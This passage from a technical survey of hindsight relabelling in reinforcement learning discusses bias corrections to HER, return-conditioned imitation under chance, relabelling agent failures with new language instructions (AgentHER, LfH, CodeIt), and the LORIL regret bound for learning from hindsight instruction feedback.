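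The method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Schramm and colleagues also limit the weights, because extreme ones make learning unstable, and a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the key example, weights in that range would lower the estimate only from 73% to 62%, so the practical version can leave much of a severe bias in place.

In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) argue that HER introduces a different bias by treating the stored action as if the policy would have chosen it for the substitute goal, when it probably would not have. Their method gives larger rewards for hindsight goals than for real goals, which pushes the policy towards the stored actions. This sped up learning on two simulated robot-arm tasks, though plain HER sometimes caught up later. The opposite weighting slowed learning down.

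ARCHER does not correct for luck. If a hindsight success in the key example counted double, the estimate for throwing would rise from 0.73 to 1.4, further from the true 0.2. Lanka and Wu's diagnosis is also doubtful, since Q-learning can learn from an action that the current policy would not choose. Their experiments do support learning from both real and hindsight goals, because agents that learned from only one kind did worse.

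HER usually uses a one-step target, so its value estimates for earlier steps are slow to reflect a later success. Multi-step methods speed this up by adding the rewards from several stored steps before using the value estimate, but this makes the result depend on old actions that may have been poor. In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) reduce this error by favouring the higher targets among those available. Their method generally learned faster than HER and earlier multi-step methods, even with ten-step targets.

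Wu and Chen restrict their study to deterministic environments, where a higher target usually means that the stored actions were better. In a random environment, a higher target could also mean that the agent was lucky, so this method might worsen the bias in the key example.

### Asking for a high score

Return-conditioned imitation replaces the goal with the return, the total reward of an attempt. Methods such as Decision Transformer label each stored attempt with its return and train a policy to predict which actions went with which returns. The user then conditions the policy on a high return. The same formula from Bayes' rule applies, with the return in place of g, and the same error occurs.

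Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this mistake with a gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another, the gamble, sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the stored attempts that earned exactly 1, a third came from gambling. A policy that copies these attempts also gambles a third of the time, so it earns −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 on average, whereas always taking the safe action would earn 1.

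They prove that, with unlimited data, such a policy can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups attempts by what the agent did, labels each attempt with its group's average return, and trains the policy on those labels. In the key example, throws would be labelled 0.2 and carries 0.5, so an agent asked for 0.5 would carry the key.

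The table gives the best average performance on three tasks that involve chance, where 1.0 is the maximum. CQL learns a value function from stored data.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify three conditions under which return-conditioned imitation comes close to the best policy. The data must contain attempts that earned the requested return, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the request must go down by each reward the agent collects along the way. With a suitable request, the shortfall is then at most

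ε(1/q + 3)H²,

where ε is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response, q is the share of attempts that earned the requested return, and H is the number of steps.

A small ε is not enough if q is small too. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but only 1% of the attempts in the data use the good action. Both actions then produce the same number of successes, so the policy picks each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 99%.

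### Guarantees with limited data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a finite-sample guarantee, a limit on the error after a given number of attempts. The error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The share q can also be tiny. In one deterministic example with H steps, the number of attempts needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, from 100,000 for 10 steps to 10 billion for 20. Value-based methods avoid this because they can combine good steps from different attempts, while return-conditioned imitation needs whole attempts that went well.

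Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, partly fix this by conditioning the policy in each state on the best return that any stored attempt achieved from there. They prove a finite-sample guarantee for their method and show that its ideal policy is at least as good as any from standard return-conditioned imitation. But that ideal can be far from the best possible policy when luck affects the outcome. In the example with the key, the best stored return comes from a success, so the policy would still throw the key 78% of the time.

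*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent analysis of GCSL. Štrupl and colleagues prove that GCSL and several related methods reach the best policy in deterministic environments. If the environment is only slightly random, performance stays close to the best after any fixed number of rounds. Their proof for unlimited rounds needs further conditions or a version of the algorithm that always keeps some randomness in its actions. In more random environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a sudden jump in performance.

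This is consistent with the example of the 99% action, because Štrupl and colleagues hold the starting policy fixed as they reduce the randomness, whereas in that example the good action also becomes rarer as the randomness shrinks. Their analysis leaves out errors from limited data, so it gives no finite-sample guarantee.

Two other papers do give guarantees for goal-reaching agents with limited data, but for different algorithms. *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) studies a method that learns a value function first and then a policy. The number of samples the method needs grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, provided the data cover the behaviour being learned.

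*How Does Goal Relabeling Improve Sample Efficiency?* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2024) analyses GOALIVE, an algorithm that uses relabelled goals to rule out wrong hypotheses faster. In the best case, relabelling exponentially reduces the paper's measure of how hard a problem is to learn. This result helps explain why relabelling can save so many attempts, but it does not bound the regret of plain GCSL. A regret bound does exist for LORIL, a method in which a teacher describes each finished attempt in words.

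## AgentHER and robot learning: relabelling failures with new instructions

People usually give agents their tasks in words, so relabelling a failure means writing a new instruction that the attempt satisfies. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) does this for language-model agents that use websites and software tools, and *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does it for robots. In both, a pretrained model writes the instruction. If the attempt doesn't satisfy that instruction, the agent learns the wrong behaviour for it.

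### When the goal is a sentence

HER requires mapping a state to a goal, which is easy when the goal is a box's position. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain that this is harder for an agent that sees through a camera and has to walk to an object, because it can approach the object from many directions. Many different images therefore satisfy the goal, and no particular set of pixels represents it.

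Many sentences can also describe the same attempt. The agent that brought the blue key to the entrance has fetched the blue key, fetched a key and carried something out of the third room. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an agent that edits words by writing search-and-replace rules. If its rule replaces every n with c, "embolden" becomes "emboldec". A teacher who sees only those two words could say that the agent replaced the last letter with c. That description fits the result but not the rule, so an agent that learned from it would associate the description with the wrong rule. The teacher in the paper's experiments therefore sees several pairs of words. Adding the pair "now" and "cow" rules out the mistaken description.

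Checking whether a sentence describes what an agent did is easier than writing that description. In *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (2024), a language model only has to decide whether a state satisfies a given goal. Small networks trained on its answers reached nearly 100% accuracy in BabyAI, but BabyAI is a grid world, where there is little doubt about what the agent has done. This is harder to judge from a video of a robot arm.

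### From simulated teachers to running programs

Fried and colleagues (2018) trained a "speaker" model to write instructions for paths through buildings, and used the labelled paths as extra training examples for navigation agents. They labelled the paths in a single round, so the examples did not change as the agents improved.

Chan and colleagues adapted HER to use sentences as goals. Their agent moves around rooms in the 3D game Doom, following instructions such as "Go to the green torch". After each attempt, a program with access to the game's internal state writes an instruction naming the object the agent reached, and the replay buffer stores a copy of the attempt with that instruction and a reward of 1. It also stores a copy with an instruction naming an object the agent did not reach and a reward of 0. With seven objects, the success rate was 80%, compared with 8% for DQN alone.

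The wording of the instructions mattered only on harder tasks. When Chan and colleagues replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code, the agent still succeeded on 80% of instructions that named one object. When instructions named two objects, it succeeded on 97% with sentences and 24% with codes. The agent trained with sentences also followed 83% of two-object instructions it had not seen in training, since it already knew the words in them. These results come from two random seeds. The labels were always true because the labelling program could read the game's state.

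Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent without any reward. A teacher describes what the agent did, and the agent learns by imitation to take the same actions when given that description as an instruction.

| Test success | Correct actions shown | Descriptions only | Success-or-failure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating photographed buildings | 32.0% | 31.9% | 20.5% |
| Editing words | 93.0% | 89.0% | 0.0% |

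To reach 30% success in navigation, the agent needed about 406,000 described attempts, compared with 45,000 demonstrations. Learning also failed to start unless some attempts came from a second policy that already produced sensible paths, so this method, like HER, needs help with exploration. When the agent came close to the correct path, the simulated teacher usually returned a request that a human had written for that path. Label quality therefore depended partly on how well the agent was doing, which may not be true with a human teacher.

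Labels are always true when they come from running a program. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on the ARC puzzles, where a program must turn each input grid into the right output grid. When a program produces the wrong grids, the method replaces the target grids with the ones the program produced, which makes the program a correct solution to the new task. CodeIt solved 59 of 400 evaluation puzzles, compared with 42 for a method that randomly altered known solutions.

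Most of the relabelled puzzles are ones nobody would set, so they can be irrelevant even though their labels are true. CodeIt therefore trains more often on programs that solve the examples in real puzzles. On a separate validation set, it solved no puzzle that needed more than 11 lines of code, though it often learned the functions used in those longer solutions.

Other papers apply relabelling to language-model agents. *BAGEL* (2024) labels web agents' attempts. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) runs the agent again on the relabelled task and stores the lessons in a knowledge base. The second run may differ from the attempt that produced the label, but relabelling raised the agent's success rate on every benchmark.

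### One failed web task, step by step

AgentHER relabels stored attempts without running the agent again. Ding estimates that standard training pipelines discard 60–75% of the attempts they collect because they keep only the successes.

One of Ding's examples comes from GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The user wants a list, with labels, of their open issues not updated in the last 30 days. The agent opens a page with 11 open issues, filters for those updated within the last 30 days and gets 8. It answers that there are 8 open issues, all recent, and no stale ones. The pipeline processes this failure in five steps.

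1. **Classify the failure.** A model or a set of keyword rules names the type of failure, decides whether the attempt contains anything reusable and gives it a weight from 0 to 1. The pipeline drops attempts below 0.3, such as those with invented observations. This one counts as a "constraint violation" with a weight of 0.82.
2. **Summarise the outcome.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, lists what the agent found, using only facts in the observations. Here the main fact is the list of 11 issues with their labels and dates.
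3. **Write a new prompt.** The same model writes a request that the attempt would satisfy, with a confidence score. It sees the original prompt only as a guide to style and has up to three tries. It now asks for all open issues assigned to the user, with labels and last-updated dates, and gives a confidence of 0.86.
4. **Verify it.** A model from another developer, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the new prompt and the whole attempt. It gives a confidence of 0.91, and the pipeline accepts the pair.
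5. **Train on it.** The agent learns to produce the attempt in response to the new prompt. A second training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the attempt more likely under the new prompt than under the old one.

The numbers in this example are inconsistent. If 8 of the 11 issues had recent updates, the other 3 were stale and were the correct answer to the original request, but Ding's account treats the set of stale issues as empty. The new prompt asks for all 11 issues, but the agent's final answer covers only 8. Both models approved this pair with high confidence, though an agent trained on it could learn to leave out old issues when a user asks for all of them.

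The new prompt is also easier than the original because it drops the date condition that the agent got wrong. In Ding's other example, the agent fails to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that is open late on Sundays, and the new prompt leaves out the requirements for a star and late Sunday opening.

The verifier, a second model, does not check every pair. If none of the three tries reaches the confidence threshold, the algorithm can keep a prompt that reached 80% of that threshold without sending it to the verifier.

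### How much AgentHER helps

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, and on ToolBench, where agents call online services. For WebArena, GPT-3.5 Turbo made 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at 612 of the tasks, and Ding used the other 200 for testing. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the failures. The table compares models trained only on successes with models also trained on relabelled failures.

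| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 29.9% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9% | 37.7% | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4% | 24.8% | 58.3% | 69.0% |

AgentHER also beat the best rival training method, which extracts reusable workflows from successes, by 3.0 to 6.2 percentage points. Relabelling all 3,000 failures cost about $3. A version without the verifier needed only half of the 500 successful attempts to match training on all of them, although this comparison leaves out the effort of collecting the failed attempts.

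Three doctoral students checked for label errors by judging whether each attempt correctly and completely demonstrated its new prompt. The next table shows the share they rejected and the 7B model's success on WebArena.

| Version | Success | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| One model as both writer and verifier | 26.0% | 4.4% |
| No verifier | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| No failure classification | 23.8% | 7.5% |
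| No confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Random prompts | 20.4% | Not measured |
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |

The confidence threshold accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. The second model's contribution is less certain, because the difference between 2.9% (4 of 137 pairs) and 5.9% (10 of 169) could be chance. The threshold also discards some good data, since the students accepted 12 of the 31 pairs it rejected.

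Even training with random prompts scored 2.6 points higher than training on successes alone. So up to 30% of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain may come from training on more web pages and more well-formed actions, whatever the instruction.

Ding tries to keep the new prompts close to real requests by telling the model to match the style and difficulty of the original. The accepted prompts cover 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the successful attempts, so they are at least varied. The students did not judge whether a user would plausibly make these requests.

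The results give only indirect evidence about whether the model learned to solve tasks that the collecting agent always failed. On all 812 tasks, including those used to collect attempts, the 7B model succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% when trained on successes, which is about the same gain as on the held-out tasks. Repeating the process with fresh failures raised success from 26.5% to 27.9% and then to 28.2%, so most of the benefit came in the first round.

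AgentHER imitates relabelled attempts, as GCSL does, and does not correct for outcomes reached by luck. This probably matters little on WebArena, where the websites mostly respond the same way each time. ToolBench is less predictable. Faulty tool calls account for a quarter of the failures there, and many of these are due to unreliable online services.

### Relabelling a robot's failures during training

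Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction, and output robot movements. Engineers usually train them on human demonstrations first, then improve them with reinforcement learning. If the robot fails every attempt in a group, GRPO gets no training signal from that group. Learning from Hindsight (LfH) relabels these groups with new instructions so that they can be used for training. It also relabels groups with some successes if their mean reward is below 0.8.

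1. The method picks one failed attempt at random. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, and writes a short instruction for what the robot did. If the robot touched nothing, the model answers "Nothing" and the method discards the label.
2. The model then checks every attempt in the group against the new instruction. It gives 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
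3. GRPO computes advantages from the new scores, and the result is added to the ordinary GRPO objective for the original instruction.

Suppose a robot fails four times to put a green container in a bowl, but once puts a roll of tape there. With "put the tape in the bowl" as the instruction, the scores might be 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.375, so the advantages are 0.625, −0.375, 0.125 and −0.375, where before they were all 0. (LfH also divides them by their standard deviation.)

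Scoring the whole group also reduces the survivorship bias that USHER corrects. The instruction is based on the outcome of one attempt, but the other attempts can fail to follow it, so the data include failures as well as successes.

The robot made these attempts while following the original instruction g, so LfH needs an off-policy correction for the new instruction g′. An exact correction multiplies a probability ratio for the current step by the ratios for all earlier steps. Over a long attempt the product shrinks to almost nothing, just as 0.94 multiplied by itself 400 times is about 0.00000000002. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step,

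ratio = π(a | o, g′) / π_old(a | o, g),

where o is what the robot observes, a is its action and π_old is the policy that made the attempt. This introduces some bias but keeps learning stable. The median ratio was 0.94 per step, whereas the median product was about 2 in a trillion. Training with the exact correction did worse than GRPO without any relabelling.

### Does the progress reach the original task?

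Chan and colleagues ran an early test of this in a grid world where the agent must reach coloured squares and avoid lava. They first trained the agent only with labels for unwanted outcomes, such as reaching the lava. It then learned to reach the coloured squares faster than an agent without this training, presumably because both tasks require the same steering.

LfH gives stronger evidence, because it trains on a task the robot cannot yet do. In one simulated task, "close the microwave", the starting policy's success rate was 0%, and training with GRPO left it at 0%. With LfH, the robot practised relabelled tasks such as putting a mug in the microwave and pulling the door open. Its success at closing the door rose to 60% after 60 training steps and eventually to 94%. By then it no longer reached for the mug when told to close the microwave.

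When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups but kept the attempts and scores the same, success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. Correct labels were therefore essential on this task, while AgentHER kept part of its gain even with random prompts.

On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that put familiar objects to new uses, LfH took 6 training steps to match the best performance GRPO reached in about 30. On three of the four task suites, that meant 384 attempts instead of 1,920. LfH also beat a version of GRPO that used a learned reward for partial progress on the original instruction. The gap in success rates can be modest, though. After 20 steps on one suite, LfH reached 29.1% and GRPO 22.8%. A method that imitated the relabelled attempts reached only 1.5%.

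Xu and colleagues then used a physical robot arm that had never put the green container in the bowl. After 160 attempts, the success rate was 56% with LfH and 22% with GRPO. The starting policy often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. GRPO can only score this as a failure, whereas the robot can learn from a label like "pick up the tape" which object "tape" refers to. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

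The paper gives no error rate for the labels, and one of the labels it shows is wrong. The model described a robot as pouring a wine bottle's contents into a bowl, although the task was only to put the bottle there. The safeguards seem to help, since removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option slowed learning. Using a vision-language model about an eighth of the size kept most of the gain.

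Easy labels are less of a problem for LfH than for AgentHER, because the robot keeps practising the original task and the new instructions involve the same objects and movements. The new instructions are useful only if the failures vary, since a robot that makes the same mistake every time gives the model little to relabel.

### Instructions for a whole path

In vision-language navigation, an agent follows directions such as "walk past the dining table and stop in the doorway". Training often lets the agent wander off the expert's path while the expert supplies the correct action at each step. The original directions then no longer describe the path the agent took. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write new directions for the whole path, including any detours. The agent then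 learns to repeat its own actions when given these directions.

Labels that describe only the result can teach the agent to take steps that the new prompt gives no reason for, such as filtering by date in the GitLab example. Labels that describe the route avoid this problem, because if the directions mention a detour, the agent is right to take it.

To keep the new directions close to real ones, the model sees one human-written example with its path. This made the wording much more similar to human directions and improved navigation. To limit the harm from false labels, the training objective weights each one:

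loss = expert loss + λ · hindsight loss.

The weight λ measures how well the directions match the images from the path, both overall and for landmarks such as a mirror or a kitchen counter. It averaged 0.52 for human directions and 0.32 for the model's. With this weight, the agent succeeded on 62.6% of routes in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 58.6% when every label had a weight of 1.

The weight is only a rough measure of whether the directions are correct. It drops if the landmarks are small or the corridor is bare, even when the directions are correct. It also ignores the order of the images, so the same directions get the same weight for a path and its reverse.

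The full method raised the navigation system's success rate on these routes by 5.4 points, from 57.2% without relabelling. On a second benchmark, where directions average 120 words instead of 32, it added only 1.0 point. Kim and colleagues suggest that accurate labels are harder to write for longer paths. The method also beat the original system's best result using 90% of the expert paths. That is a small reduction, and the method still needs an expert to supply the correct action at every step.

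## LORIL: a regret bound for learning from hindsight instructions

The studies of relabelled instructions so far mostly report success rates after training and don't limit how many instructions an agent gets wrong while it learns. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) proves such a limit for an algorithm called LORIL ("Learning in LOw-Rank models from Instruction Labels"). The limit holds only if the agent starts with a good numerical summary of every possible response. The paper also proves that without some assumption of this kind, no algorithm can keep regret low when there are many possible responses.

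### The protocol

Learning takes place over T rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The world gives the agent a context s, such as the layout of a house, and an instruction x.
2. The agent produces a response y, which can be a whole trajectory.
3. A teacher describes the response with an instruction x′. The probability of each description is P(x′ | y, s).
4. The agent earns a hidden reward of P(x | y, s), the probability that the teacher would have described this response with the original instruction.

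The agent sees the description x′, but never the reward or a correct response, so the teacher doesn't need to know how to control the robot. Each instruction can depend on everything in earlier rounds, and may even be the one that makes learning hardest.

Suppose the teacher in the building with the keys describes two responses with these probabilities.

| Response | "Fetch the red key" | "Fetch the blue key" | "Bring a key to the entrance" |
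|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the red key | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Brings the blue key | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An agent told to fetch the red key earns 0.6 if it brings the red key and 0 if it brings the blue one, so the mistake adds 0.6 to its regret. Over all rounds,

Regret(T) = Σₜ [max P(xₜ | y, sₜ) − P(xₜ | yₜ, sₜ)],

where the maximum is over all possible responses y, and yₜ is the response the agent gave. Even a perfect response earns less than 1 here, because the teacher sometimes uses other words, but it adds no regret.

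If the rewards were the logarithms of these probabilities, an agent that brought the blue key in the first round would have infinite regret however well it did afterwards, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Misra and colleagues also considered P(y | x, s), the probability of the response given the instruction, but using it would require an assumption about how common each response is to begin with.

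LORIL avoids the error that GCSL makes with lucky outcomes. GCSL in effect learns P(y | x, s), so it copies throws of the key partly because throws are common in the data. LORIL instead learns P(x | y, s). If the response is a decision to throw or carry the key, and the teacher describes where the key ends up, the agent learns that throws reach the entrance 20% of the time and carries 50%, however many throws it has made. Throws that land elsewhere lower the estimated probability that a throw reaches the entrance, because the probabilities of all the descriptions of a response must add up to 1.

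### Why the general problem is too hard

The lower bound uses a setting with one context, two instructions A and B that are equally likely in each round, and K responses. For all but one of the responses, the teacher answers A or B with equal probability. For the remaining response, the teacher answers A with probability 1/2 + ε and B with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε = √(K/T). The agent should give that response when the instruction is A and any other response when it is B. Each mistake adds ε to the regret.

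Misra and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some choice of the odd response leads to

Regret(T) ≥ √(KT)/8

with a probability of at least 1/(4e), or about 9%. The theorem needs at least 22 responses and 434 rounds. T must also be at least 4K, since otherwise 1/2 + ε would exceed 1.

With K = 10,000 responses and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ε is 0.1 and the bound is √(10,000 × 1,000,000)/8 = 12,500, equivalent to 125,000 mistakes that each add 0.1 to the regret. An agent that never looked for the odd response would have a regret of about 50,000, so even the best algorithm may avoid only three quarters of that.

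A million rounds are enough to try each response 100 times. The odd response should then get the description A about 60 times, but around 280 of the ordinary responses will also get it at least 60 times by luck. To tell them apart, the agent has to keep trying responses that are probably wrong. It also learns nothing about the other responses from trying one.

K is enormous for trajectories because the number of possible trajectories multiplies with every step. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about 1.1 trillion possible trajectories over 20 steps. In a million rounds, it could try fewer than one in a million of them.

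### A teacher that a few numbers can describe

To learn about many responses from one description, the agent needs to know which responses are alike. Misra and colleagues assume that the teacher's probabilities have the form

P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s) = f₁(x)g₁(y, s) + … + f_d(x)g_d(y, s).

The function g summarises a response and its context as a list of d numbers, and f does the same for an instruction. This is a low-rank assumption because a table of the probabilities, with a row for every instruction and a column for every response, would have rank at most d. The agent knows g and has to learn f.

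In the key example, f and g each need only two numbers. Let g be (1, 0) for every trajectory that brings the red key and (0, 1) for every trajectory that brings the blue one. Then f("fetch the red key") is (0.6, 0) and f("bring a key to the entrance") is (0.4, 0.4). Once the agent has learned these values, it can predict the teacher's descriptions of billions of trajectories it has never tried.

The name "low-rank" emphasizes the wrong property, though. The world in the lower bound has only two instructions, so its table has two rows and a rank of at most 2. Low rank alone therefore cannot prevent high regret. An agent that knows g avoids the lower bound because it can see from the start which response differs from the rest. It then only has to find out whether that response makes A or B more likely.

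### The algorithm

LORIL goes through five steps in each round.

1. It fits f to all the descriptions so far by maximum likelihood. That means choosing the function f̂, from a set F of candidates, that gives the observed descriptions the highest probability:

   f̂ₜ = the f in F that maximises Σ log[f(x′) · g(y, s)], summed over past rounds.

2. It records which kinds of response it has tried in a covariance matrix,

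   Σ̂ₜ = I/t + Σ g(y, s)g(y, s)ᵀ, also summed over past rounds,

   where I is the identity matrix.

3. It gives each possible response an exploration bonus,

   bₜ(y, s) = cₜ · √(g(y, s)ᵀ Σ̂ₜ⁻¹ g(y, s)),

   which is large if the agent has rarely tried anything similar. The multiplier cₜ grows slowly with the number of rounds and the size of F.

4. It picks the response with the highest sum of estimated probability and bonus, f̂ₜ(xₜ) · g(y, sₜ) + bₜ(y, sₜ).

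5. It stores that response with the teacher's description.

The original instruction affects only the choice in step 4. The agent learns from the description instead, as in other forms of hindsight relabelling.

Suppose the agent has brought the red key 100 times and the blue key 25 times. The teacher described 42 of the red-key attempts and 9 of the blue-key attempts as "bring a key to the entrance", so the estimates for this instruction are 0.42 and 0.36. The square roots in the bonus are about 1/√100 = 0.1 and 1/√25 = 0.2. With a multiplier of 1, the totals are 0.52 for the red key and 0.56 for the blue one, so the agent brings the blue key. Under this approach, called optimism under uncertainty, the agent treats each response as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. If the blue key is worse, more attempts will shrink its bonus until the agent stops choosing it.

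### Why the regret grows slowly

The proof first shows that the bonus is large enough to cover the error in the estimate. That error is (f(x) − f̂ₜ(x)) · g(y, s), where f is the true function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of two factors. The first measures how far f̂ₜ is from f on the kinds of response tried so far, and the maximum-likelihood fit keeps it below cₜ with high probability. The second is the square root in the bonus, so the product is at most bₜ(y, s).

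The second step limits the regret in a single round. The best response's true probability is at most its estimate plus its bonus, and the agent chose the response with the highest such sum. The chosen response's sum exceeds its true probability by at most twice its bonus, once for the error in the estimate and once for the bonus itself, so the regret in that round is at most 2bₜ(yₜ, sₜ).

The last step is to add up the bonuses. If all responses were alike, the bonus would shrink in proportion to 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T. When each response is represented by d numbers, responses can be unfamiliar to the agent in d different directions, so the sum grows roughly as √(Td).

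With a probability of at least 1 − 3δ, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses, the result is

Regret(T) ≤ C · [B + √(log(T|F|/δ))] · √(Td log(1 + TB)).

C is a constant, B is an upper limit on the lengths of the vectors f(x) and g(y, s), and |F| is the number of candidate functions. Ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √(Td log(T|F|)), so the average regret per round shrinks as T grows. The formula does not include the number of responses, K.

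Misra and colleagues add that the bound doesn't depend on the number of instructions either, but |F| can depend on it. In their first experiment, the model learns 10 numbers for each of 2,000 instructions. If each of these 20,000 numbers has 16 bits, log|F| is about 222,000. √(Td log|F|) then exceeds T, the most an agent could lose, until T reaches about 2.2 million. The experiment lasted about 1,750 rounds, so the bound gives the rate at which regret grows but doesn't usefully limit its size in that experiment. A language model uses the same parameters for every instruction, so |F| depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of instructions.

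### Two small experiments

In the first experiment, Misra and colleagues randomly generated a teacher that satisfied all their assumptions, with 2,000 instructions, 10 responses and d = 10. They compared LORIL with an agent that responded at random, a greedy agent that used LORIL's fit without its bonus, and an ε-greedy agent, which was greedy but occasionally responded at random. Over three runs, LORIL averaged 12.3% less regret than the next best method.

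In each round of the second experiment, the agent saw five images of coloured shapes and had to select the one that matched an instruction such as "A red circle". The teacher then described the selected image using one of ten sentence templates. Because g wasn't supplied, the researchers trained a small network to compress each image into 16 numbers and used those. The model that predicted the teacher's sentences was also a neural network, and the low-rank assumption didn't hold. LORIL still had 4.8% less regret than the next best method over five runs.

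This second experiment may not use the theory's definition of regret. If the teacher used all ten templates equally often, no sentence would have a probability above 0.1, so an agent could lose at most 0.1 per round, or about 60 over the 600 or so rounds. The published curves rise above 300, which suggests that the researchers counted wrong selections instead.

These results are weak evidence for the bonus. There were few runs, and Misra and colleagues chose each method's settings by its final regret, trying nine combinations for LORIL and four for the ε-greedy agent. They also replaced the theoretical multiplier with a constant. They note that they did not design either task to make exploration difficult, which could explain the small gains.

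More importantly, neither experiment tested the theory's main advantage, that regret doesn't depend on the number of responses. One experiment had 10 responses and d = 10, so the summary g was no shorter than a list of the responses. The image task had only five responses, each described by 16 numbers.

### How much the assumptions ask for

The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows g. If g leaves out the colour of the key, trajectories with the red and blue keys look identical to the agent, and more descriptions won't teach it the difference. Misra and colleagues suggest getting g from a pretrained model, which is more plausible for images and text than for the movements of an unfamiliar robot. The image task shows that a learned summary can work, at least for coloured shapes.

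The teacher also defines what counts as success. A colour-blind teacher might describe both keys as red, and an agent that brought the blue key would then have no regret. Misra and colleagues warn that a language model used as the teacher could pass its hallucinations and biases on to the robot.

A teacher's choice of wording affects the reward even when the teacher is accurate. If the teacher used "bring a key to the entrance" for 40% of red-key attempts but only 10% of blue-key attempts, bringing the blue key would add 0.3 to the regret, although it fully satisfies the instruction. The regret measures how well the agent matches the teacher's wording, which is only a rough measure of how well it follows instructions.

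The proof assumes that the teacher's description depends only on the response and the context. It would not cover AgentHER, where the model that writes the new prompt also sees the original prompt, though only as a guide to style.

Finally, in step 4 the agent must find the best of all possible responses. Checking each one is easy with 10 responses but infeasible with a trillion. Misra and colleagues suggest training a second model to propose a limited number of responses, from which the agent picks the one with the highest total, but they did not test this. The bound would no longer apply directly, because the best response might not be among the proposals.

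*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives a reason to take this problem seriously. It studies learners that can explore only by sampling responses from a model, and proves that they cannot learn with efficient computation unless the starting model covers good responses, meaning it gives them a reasonable probability. The learning problem is different, but a proposal model that almost never suggests the right trajectory would presumably cause similar trouble for LORIL.

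### Later work on the same difficulties

The exploration bonus has also proved useful outside this protocol. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes the same kind of bonus, using a language model's internal representations in place of g. It uses the bonus to select varied responses or adds it to the reward during training, and reports significant improvements. This supports taking g from a pretrained model, although the method learns from rewards rather than descriptions.

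Other theories don't require a known g because they use a different kind of feedback. In interaction-grounded learning, the agent sees a reaction that depends on a hidden reward, such as a user's behaviour on a recommendation site, and must infer the reward from it. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) allows different users to react differently to the same reward and proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the regret guarantees to agents that act over several steps and earn a reward at the end, whereas LORIL treats a whole trajectory as a single choice.

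In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study a user who corrects the agent's text. They assume the user turns any response into the best one with at least some minimum probability, which need not shrink as the number of possible responses grows. This helps when the response space is huge, because the feedback sometimes contains the best response. But the user must be able to produce that response, and hindsight instructions are attractive because they don't require this of the teacher.

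*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) offers a more general starting point. It analyses learning with hidden rewards in large, structured problems, and its guarantees cover the quality of the final policy, not the regret during learning. The analysis builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn and act well at the same time. Misra and colleagues name this coefficient as a promising basis for future algorithms. Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound for critiques without assuming that the agent knows how the feedback is generated, but the agent must be able to check guesses about the task against that feedback. None of these papers proves a regret bound for hindsight instructions when g is unknown.

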